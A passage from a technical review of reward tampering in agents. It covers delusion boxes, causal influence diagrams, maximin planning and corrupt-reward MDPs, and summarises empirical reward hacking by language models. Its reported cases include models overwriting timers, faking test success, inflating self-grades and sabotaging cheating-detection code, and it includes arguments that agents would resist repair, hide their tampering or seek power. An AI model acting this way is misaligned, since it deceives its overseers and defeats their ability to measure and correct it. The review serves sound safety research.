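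The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, discounted by γ. The law would then depend on γ, whereas learnability requires the laws to stay the same as γ approaches 1. For example, suppose that under some law the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and after that turns things to gold. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective lifespan of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ at 0.9999, it lives for about 10,000 steps and would have to spend 5,000 of them touching the stove to test the law. A more farsighted agent would live longer, but the test would still take half its life. If the limit were 10,000 burns whatever the value of γ, a sufficiently farsighted agent could test the law in a small fraction of its life.

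An agent can still fail if we require the best policy under its prior instead of any policy with low regret. Suppose its observations spell out a Morse code message promising a thousand 0s if it plays Y until step 1,000. The agent complies, but the 0s never come. A new message then promises 10,000 0s if it plays Y until step 10,000. The agent may keep complying if it has a contrived prior in which the only likely laws that produce Morse code also force the adversary to keep its latest promise. It would reason that an adversary free to choose the observations would have shown it 1s, so the promise must be binding. An ordinary Bayesian agent with a similar prior can fall for such messages for about 18% of its expected lifespan. A prior that favours simple laws might protect both kinds of agent.

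### How quickly the agent learns

Learnability concerns only the limit, whereas regret bounds show how fast an agent approaches it. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied bandits in which linear equations constrain the average outcome of each action, and proved that an agent can keep its total regret over T rounds growing only in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round then falls roughly tenfold for every hundredfold increase in rounds.

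Appel and Kosoy improved this bound from quadratic to linear in the dimension of the class of laws. They also proved a bound for episodic robust MDPs. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, regret is at most on the order of H · √(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

Appel and Kosoy's agent makes its forecasts with a kind of prediction market. Each law has a bettor that profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts keep breaking it. The market sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever. But a forecast can obey a law and still be too optimistic. For example, if the law is that a machine pays at least 0.7 and the machine actually pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but doesn't break the law. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the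 market forecasts too much reward.

They do not show how to run their method efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case, where the actions and outcomes are points in two balls and the reward is linear. The agent estimates which average outcomes each action could have, and plays the action with the best worst case within that estimate. The estimate starts small, which makes the agent optimistic about the law, and it grows when observations fall well outside it. A first version had regret of order T^(2/3). The language model GPT-6 Astra helped them reduce this to √T, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

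Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all possible probabilities for a finite list of results. With a simplex, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning with a known law is easy but learning is still hard.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it ordinary probabilities and no adversary, its choices in four two-armed bandits exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

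They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where the environment responds to the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate, which gives the highest average reward.

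Learning did matter in a third test, with two arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent does not know which arm is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000, but not in a safe one. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent lets the adversary choose whether it is risky. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

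| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The agent avoided the better arm, so it gathered hardly any evidence that the arm was safe.

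In another test, the payoff probabilities could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case. Some of these chose the first arm, but the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

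The infra-Bayesian agent would not switch even if the first arm kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive in order to lower its reward as soon as the agent chose it. The agent can forgo as much as 0.3 reward per step forever, and they report that its regret still grows linearly with time. But the agent in this test had only one law. If it also considered the law that the first arm always gives at least 0.6 on average, and that law were true, low regret under it would require the agent to average about 0.6 per step in the long run, so it could not settle for 0.4.

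## When does an agent gain by tampering, and do trained models do it?

A robot that tapes over its dirt sensor gains only if its objective depends on the sensor reading. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents with different objectives, each given an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything an agent observes, including its reward, first passes through the box, which the agent can program at every step to change the observations however it likes. The agents are idealised in that they plan perfectly and consider every environment that a computer program could generate.

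### Four agents and a delusion box

An ordinary reinforcement learner wants high observed reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent believes with probability P that a delusion box exists. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect an average of at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

where r̄ is the average reward it can earn honestly in a world with a box. The last term generously assumes that honest work earns the maximum in a world without one. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If it can earn 0.75 honestly, the threshold is 0.8. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as sure of the box as it needs to be.

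A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal that it recognises from its observations, and each extra step halves the value of getting there. If reaching the goal would take ten steps without the box, and the box could show the right observations in three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its observations correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It is the only one of the four that does not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had made up.

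Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simple case where the box changes the reward but the agent still sees everything else, the best policy for the reinforcement learner is the same as for an agent that only wants to keep its code intact. This is because its reward is already 1 and can fall only if something changes its code. Such an agent would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to repair it. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because they don't prove every step.

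### Hibbard's reply

The three agents that use the box all judge their success by what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes an agent that learns a model of its environment, then calculates its utility (how good it considers a situation) from the state of the world according to that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his beliefs about them, and watching a film does not change those beliefs.

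In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three variables that are each true or false. They follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It could also replace its observations with values it chooses, but this would not make its guesses correct, and it would lose track of the cycle. After 70 steps of seeing invented values, it would guess correctly only about 72% of the time, whereas an agent that keeps watching the real variables is always right. Hibbard proves that the agent does not tamper with its observations.

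He acknowledges that he has shown this for examples and not for a broad class of agents. The result also depends on the 1% chance of an unexpected change, because in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned its model would no longer need to observe and would lose nothing by deluding itself. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in the model it eventually learns. That model needs to be accurate as well, although Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, notes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself while drying its hair because it mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer.

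Everitt and Hutter objected in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still favour self-delusion, because the sensor is part of the world. They construct a utility function equal to the reward as altered by the agent's own delusion. This is a valid function of the state, and it is highest when the delusion fixes the reward at 1. Hibbard replied privately that his utility functions were different in spirit. That seems fair, but the example shows that designers must also make sure the utility function depends on what the sensor measures, such as the floor, and not on the sensor itself.

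### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a situation an agent can use to get reward. It has three kinds of node: squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For a robot that chooses once between sweeping and taping over its sensor, the solid arrows form two paths:

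decision → floor → observed reward

decision → sensor → observed reward

The designers want the robot to use the first path. To say when an agent has a reason to use the second, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision d such that

E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

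Here o is what the agent observes before deciding, and U is its total reward. U(X_d) is the total reward the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else.

Suppose the sensor always recognises dirt but recognises a clean floor only 90% of the time. Sweeping then has an expected reward of 0.9 and taping has a reward of 1, so the best policy is to tape. If the robot taped but the sensor stayed uncovered, as it would have if the robot had swept, the sensor would detect the dirt and the reward would drop from 1 to 0. Because the reward changes, the robot has an incentive to control the sensor.

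An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a sensor even when its best policy does not tamper. The incentive exists if control over the sensor, without the decision's other effects, would make a difference to the reward. Suppose the tape falls off half the time before the sensor takes its reading. Taping then has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the robot sweeps, for an expected reward of 0.9. But if it could have both the clean floor and the taped sensor, its expected reward would be 0.95, so it still has the incentive.

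*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a reward.

One direction of the proof is short. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. In the second case, X changes but the reward does not. Either way, the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive.

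Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, the paper shows how to choose relationships between the variables that create an incentive. Other relationships may create none, as when the tape is transparent and leaves the robot's sensor reading unchanged. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also note that an agent cannot gain by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but confirming one requires knowing the actual relationships between the variables.

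They apply the method to a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. One setting determines whether each rock counts as +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can change a setting by standing on its tile. At the start the settings wrongly reward rocks, but they become correct if the agent visits the user. The diagram has a path from the agent's actions through the settings to the reward, so the agent may gain by tampering, and in this world it does. The policy with the highest observed reward sets both settings to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

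If every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a camera to find dirt, but whose reward is not computed from the camera's images, has a reason to wipe the lens and none to cover it. An agent can still affect something it has no incentive to affect, as when the robot kicks dust onto the lens by accident.

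The method also cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and it works poorly when the causal relationships change over time. Its conclusions depend on a correct diagram. If the designers forget that the robot can reach the sensor, they leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that there is no incentive to tamper.

### A proof that tampering dominates

A diagram with a path leaves open whether tampering pays. Africa and Ting give conditions under which it always does. In their model, the observed reward depends only on the agent's observation. Task actions can change the observation only by changing the world, whereas a tampering action can change it directly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are three assumptions:

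- The agent can tamper in every state.
- Tampering always produces an expected observed reward of 1.
- Task actions always have an expected observed reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.

The proof compares two ways to begin. An agent that tampers at every step has an observed return of 1, and no policy can do better. Now suppose the agent begins with a task action. The first step has a weight of 1 − γ in the return and contributes at most (1 − γ) · r. All the later steps together have a weight of γ, and even if the agent tampers from then on, they contribute at most γ. The difference between the two is at least

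1 − (1 − γ) · r − γ = (1 − γ) · (1 − r)

which is greater than zero. This is true in every state, so an optimal agent tampers at every step. (Africa and Ting do not scale returns by 1 − γ, so their difference is 1 − r.) The size of the difference does not matter. An optimal agent would give up the task for a gain of 0.001.

The first assumption is often false, since an agent usually has to do something before it can tamper. Suppose a robot can get an average reward of 0.9 per step without tampering, and the tape is in a cupboard k steps away. If it gets no reward on the way and 1 at every step after that, its discounted average reward is γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, fetching the tape is worthwhile if the cupboard is at most 10 steps away. With γ at 0.999, it is worthwhile up to 105 steps away. So a more farsighted agent has more opportunities to gain by tampering.

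The designers may also catch the robot. Suppose that after each step of tampering there is a 1% chance that they switch it off for good. With γ at 0.99, the return from tampering falls from 1 to about 0.50, which is less than the return from honest work. Tampering would have the higher return only if the chance of being caught were below about 0.11% per step. If the robot could lower that chance, it would have a reason to do so, much as Ring and Orseau's agent has a reason to protect its own code.

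The second assumption is stronger than necessary, because tampering only has to yield more reward than task actions do. If tampering always produced a reward of 0.95 and task actions never more than 0.9, the same proof would work with 0.95 in place of 1. If tampering works in some states but not others, however, the agent has to plan and the simple proof no longer applies.

The third assumption fails whenever honest work can earn the maximum reward. The original cleaning robot gains nothing from tape once the floor is clean. But taping is quicker than sweeping, so at the start it still has the higher return. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for tampering to increase the return, but not necessary. Making the task easy doesn't reliably remove the incentive either, because occasional sensor errors keep the rewards for honest work below 1.

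All of this concerns the policy that is optimal for the observed reward. Training may produce something else.

### Does a trained agent seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will probably not have reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His argument is mainly about model-free policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely after those actions lead to reward and do not need the agent to predict its reward or plan for it.

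Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so. On Turner's account, this strengthens habits such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it still has no reason to press it, because it has come to care about putting rubbish in bins, and pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons instead.

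Turner argues that training favours agents that seek anything that goes along with reward just as much as agents that seek reward itself. Turner is replying to the objection that training favours reward optimisers because they get a lot of reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching the one red object in a maze, for example, training equally favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but most people care about other things.

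Certain learning algorithms provably end up with an optimal policy, which would tamper under the assumptions of Africa and Ting. But the proofs require the agent to learn the consequences of every action, including very harmful ones, and real agents do not explore that thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would inevitably find out how rewarding hard drugs are and then cross the world to get them.

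How much an agent explores matters, because a policy gradient method will reinforce tampering as readily as sweeping if the agent tampers and then gets high reward. Turner accepts this, and advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. If an agent tampers by chance in one episode in a million, the chance that it tampers at least once in 100,000 episodes of training is about 10%. The chance could be far higher if the agent started with some idea of how to tamper.

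Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that learns how its actions affect its reward and plans to maximize it. Cohen explains their thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number is always right, so the thought experiment assumes away the problem of measuring what people want.

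The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. Another is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit everything the agent has observed, but they predict different rewards if the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. A curious agent would try this, get a reward of 1, and conclude that its reward depends on what the camera records. It would then have a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it.

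The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with such hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong bias towards the intended hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent loses little by running the test, and that its actions can affect the camera or something else between the box and the reward. An agent with a strong enough bias might never try the paper, and an agent that could not reach any of the equipment could not use what it learned.

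These two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that the agent plans to maximise reward, whereas Turner doubts that ordinary training produces such an agent. He agrees that AIXI, an idealised agent like the ones Ring and Orseau studied, would seize control of its reward, but he does not think real agents are becoming more like AIXI. The two sides disagree about agents that have never tampered in training and then get an opportunity. Once an agent has tampered and received the reward, both accounts predict that it will probably tamper again.

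Turner returned to the subject in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. By then, language models often found unintended ways to score well on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the expected answer for each test. He argues that this is gaming, whereas his earlier essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself. But he gave up his argument that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it had a concept of reward. A language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner therefore considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training alone will not produce them.

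Some readers were not convinced that the distinction matters much. One wrote that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what the grader checks than to what people intended, and may include interfering with the test code. Such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward optimiser. Another reader mentioned a model that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer instead. This is tampering in the terms of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, because the timer supplies the input to the reward function, whether or not the model was aiming for reward. The motive still matters for prevention, because protecting the computer that calculates the reward is more urgent if the model would tamper with it whenever it could.

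### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested their theory on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program compared the answers with reference answers. For the summaries it used ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with the reference.

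The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and the reward was the program's score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade affected the reward. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the policy gradient methods that Turner's argument covers.

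Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

On summarisation, Llama's selfgrade reward rose to around 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral also inflated its grades in the selfgrade condition, but still got 75% of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition a correct answer earns nothing unless the model gives its correct answers higher grades. Mistral may instead have kept an ability it already had.

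The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions on summarisation is the best evidence that control over the reward caused inflation. The 0.55 in the honest condition is harder to interpret, because a good summary can share few words with the reference and get a low ROUGE score. A model that graded such a summary 0.7 might be judging it fairly, though Africa and Ting call the 0.55 overconfidence.

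The experiment fits the dominance proof unusually well, because a model can always give itself a grade of 1 and nobody checks. This counts as tampering in the sense that the model controls the measurement, although the designers gave it that control. The experiment does not settle whether reward was the models' goal. REINFORCE makes high grades more common because high reward follows them, so Turner's account predicts the same result. To learn more, researchers would have to give a trained model a new way to raise its reward and see whether the model used it.

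### Evidence from larger models

Denison and colleagues (2024) tried something like this in an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. In the early tasks the model could score well by flattering the user, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit a file containing its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Training had not directly rewarded this tampering, but it was very rare, and Turner cites the result in support of his view.

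More recent models tamper much more often, at least with test scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When o3 had to speed up a program, it sometimes changed the timer so that the program only appeared to run fast. In another task, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and submitted it. Changing the timer is tampering, but copying the answer is closer to gaming because the scoring program still worked as designed.

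METR found such behaviour in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks the model could usually see how the scoring worked. This may explain much of the difference and fits the theory that access matters, although the tasks differed in other ways too. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour was what the user wanted, it said no every time, so it was not simply confused about the task. The scores in these tests were not training rewards, so the tests show that o3 will tamper with a measurement of its success, but not whether it would choose a higher reward over a completed task.

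In November 2025, Anthropic provided stronger evidence about training itself in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues had a language model read documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. In one trick, the model's program stopped before the tests had run and reported success. In another, the model added a file that changed the test results from failed to passed. Both tricks are reward tampering because they falsify the result on which the reward is based, and here that reward was actually used to train the model.

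The researchers made the tampering easier to discover by supplying the documents and selecting the tasks, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a model would find such tricks by itself. But it does show what happens once a model knows about them, which is the situation that made Turner less confident about his earlier argument.

The training also changed how the model behaved elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. Much the same reward and tampering therefore produced different models, which supports Turner's claim that reward shapes an agent without fixing what it wants. The result is less reassuring about tampering itself,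 because the model learned to tamper in both cases.

None of these experiments establishes whether a model wanted reward for its own sake, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its motives. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, or may be repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

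## Does worst-case planning stop an agent from tampering with its reward?

A maximin agent plans against an imaginary adversary, and whether this keeps it from tampering depends on what the adversary controls. If the agent expects the adversary to lower its observed reward, it has a reason to take control of that reward. It doesn't have this reason if it expects the adversary to choose the true reward, because forging a reading doesn't change the true reward, although a false reading can still mislead the agent.

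### When the adversary controls the observed reward

Suppose a cleaning robot believes its lens is sound with probability 0.8 and scratched otherwise. Honest work gives an average observed reward of 0.95 if the lens is sound and 0.2 if it is scratched. The robot also has two kinds of tape it could use to cover the sensor. Plain tape always gives an observed reward of 0.7. Shiny tape sticks with probability 0.9, giving an observed reward of 1 if it sticks and 0 if it does not.

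| Choice | Lowest return | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Plain tape | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shiny tape | 0 | 0.9 |

If the robot has only plain tape, it works honestly when it maximises expected return and tampers when it follows a maximin policy. If it has only shiny tape, the reverse is true. Both results follow directly from the definitions. Randomising does not help the maximin robot, because the lens may be scratched and the shiny tape may also fail to stick, in which case any mixture earns less than the maximin choice alone.

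The probabilities here describe what the robot does not know. If they described chance events instead, such as a lens that fogs up one day in five, both kinds of robot would decide based on averages and make the same choices.

A maximin robot would use the plain tape even if it were 99.9% sure that its lens was sound. The designers could prevent this by fitting a lens so good that honest work never earns less than 0.7. They could also try to make all tampering unreliable, but that deters the robot only while it has no way to make tampering reliable. Suppose the robot can ensure that the shiny tape sticks by preparing first, but earns no reward while it prepares. With γ at 0.99, a robot that maximises expected return will prepare for at most 10 steps, the same limit as when it had to fetch tape from a cupboard. The maximin robot will prepare for up to 160 steps, because honest work guarantees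 it only 0.2.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes similar preparation on a much larger scale. It argues that a highly capable reward maximiser would try to preserve itself and gather enough power to tamper safely forever. Until then, it might pursue ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion. The argument concerns agents that maximise expected reward, but the tape example suggests that worst-case planning would make such preparation more attractive.

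Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) finds a similar pattern with money. It proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, which is milder than maximin because probabilities still count. The suggested utility of having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−α · w)

where a higher α means more risk aversion. With α at 0.01, an AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of owning the universe. Small payments could therefore keep it from attempting a takeover that might fail, much as the maximin robot avoids tape that might not stick.

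But too much risk aversion makes small, safe thefts attractive. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07. Forethought also finds that a risk-averse AI would have a motive to take over in order to make the future more predictable, but this motive is so weak that slightly higher payments would outweigh it. Payments would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain a takeover would succeed. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* also raises concerns about using risk aversion to prevent tampering.

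### When the agent is unsure what its reward measures

The maximin robot used the plain tape because it was sure the tape would work. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that is less sure. It has many models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, and it plans for the worst of them. It can also ask a mentor, such as a trusted person, to choose an action for it.

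Suppose an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters. In another, it is how satisfied the operator is. Honest work earns 0.8 in both models. Seizing the keyboard earns 1 in the keyboard model and, say, 0.1 in the satisfaction model.

With γ at 0.99, an ordinary Bayesian agent could seize the keyboard for one step and go back to work if that fails. This experiment returns 0.793 in the satisfaction model, slightly less than the 0.8 that honest work guarantees, so it is worthwhile if the agent gives the keyboard model a probability above about 3.4%. The pessimistic agent never runs the experiment, because 0.793 is less than 0.8.

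This protection lasts only while the satisfaction model stays among the models the agent considers. If the operator mistyped and gave a reward of 1 for bad work, that would be strong evidence for the keyboard model. Cohen and Hutter present the argument informally and warn that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

A more general theorem in the same paper avoids this weakness. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent seizing the keyboard, there is a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The two models predict the same observations before the event, so no typing error or other evidence can make the agent favour one over the other. As long as the agent takes the second model into account, the worst case of seizing the keyboard is 0, the lowest possible return. The agent will instead choose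 an action with a better worst case, or ask the mentor if there is none.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the model with the zero rewards. If w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. With β at 0.99, the formula gives no guarantee at all.

Planning for the worst case over observed reward can prevent tampering if the agent can never rule out that tampering ends badly. In the long run, the agent still earns at least as much as the mentor and almost never asks for help. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

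The result holds only if the agent's models include the true environment and can detect the event. It does not cover an event that has already happened, so a mentor who seized the keyboard once would remove the protection. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that nobody could run such an agent except with very simple models.

### When the adversary controls the true reward

In the corrupt-reward MDP of Everitt and colleagues (2017), every state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. The agent knows its current state and the observed reward, but never sees the true reward. It knows which combinations of transition probabilities, true rewards and corruption functions are possible, but not which one is real.

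Maximin does not help if any reward function could be the true one, because all policies then have the same worst-case value. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure an agent by its largest regret, calculated from the true reward.

They first prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the true reward function and the corruption function could be anything, then for every policy π

largest regret of π ≥ ½ · largest regret of the worst policy

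The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. For example, a house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 in the kitchen. If these are the true rewards, then the true rewards in the mirror image are 0 in the shower and 0.7 in the kitchen.

The robot sees the same rewards in the original environment and its mirror image, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards over t steps therefore add up to t across the two. Let G be the robot's total true reward in the original environment, M the best possible total there and m the worst. Its regret in the original is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m and the robot earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret any policy could have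 in the original environment, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

In the example, staying in the shower has a regret of 0 per step in the original and 0.7 in the mirror image, and staying in the kitchen has the reverse. Choosing between the rooms with a single coin toss has an expected regret of 0.35 per step in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because observed reward gives no information about true reward if any corruption is possible. They see it as a reason to state exactly what one assumes about how the two are related.

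### Why a better objective is not enough

The problem becomes much easier under three further assumptions. First, the designers may have ensured that some states are safe, meaning free of corruption, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Second, the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Third, high rewards are common. At least half the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a third have 2/3 or more, and so on.

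Everitt and colleagues consider two Bayesian agents under these assumptions. One maximises expected observed reward. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, an approach related to the value learning that Everitt and Hutter (2016) had proposed. They prove that even with these assumptions, there are problems where both agents have an average regret per step as high as

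1 − 1/|S|

where |S| is the number of states that could be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99.

Suppose there are five rooms with observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and at most two of the readings are false. After visiting every room, the first agent settles in the room that shows 1. But the readings of 0.2 and 1 could both be false, with the true rewards of those two rooms swapped. The agent would then earn 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1, so its regret would be 0.8.

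The second agent would avoid corrupt rooms, but it can't find out which ones are corrupt. Unless its beliefs make it exactly indifferent between rooms, it also settles in a single room, and the same construction works with that room. The theorem concerns the worst case, so the agent may still do well on average if its prior is accurate. But the worst case is realistic when the agent's search for high readings leads it to the corrupt state, as with the robot in the shower.

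### Cross-checking

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If the shower makes the robot's sensor give a false reading, nothing the robot observes elsewhere contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore extend the model so that an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward of another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower.

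Suppose corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the entire true reward function if, for each state, it can receive reports from either

- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent learns the true reward function in finite expected time. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward then tends to zero. Their upper bound on the learning time is almost 10¹⁷ steps for a five-by-five grid with five possible moves, though a real agent should need far fewer.

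In a small example with two states, at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives a report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If these matching reports were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can trust them. An ordinary reinforcement learner would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, but not both, so the learner could rule out only that the first state is worth 1 and the second 0.

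An agent that learns by watching a person may not have enough independent reports. In another example, the agent sees the person try to stay in a certain room, though the person leaves it half the time. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and succeed half the time while something in the room makes the agent misperceive what they do. Both explanations fit everything the agent will ever see, because the person's actions have no effect in the other room. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it will stay in the room forever, even if the person hates it.

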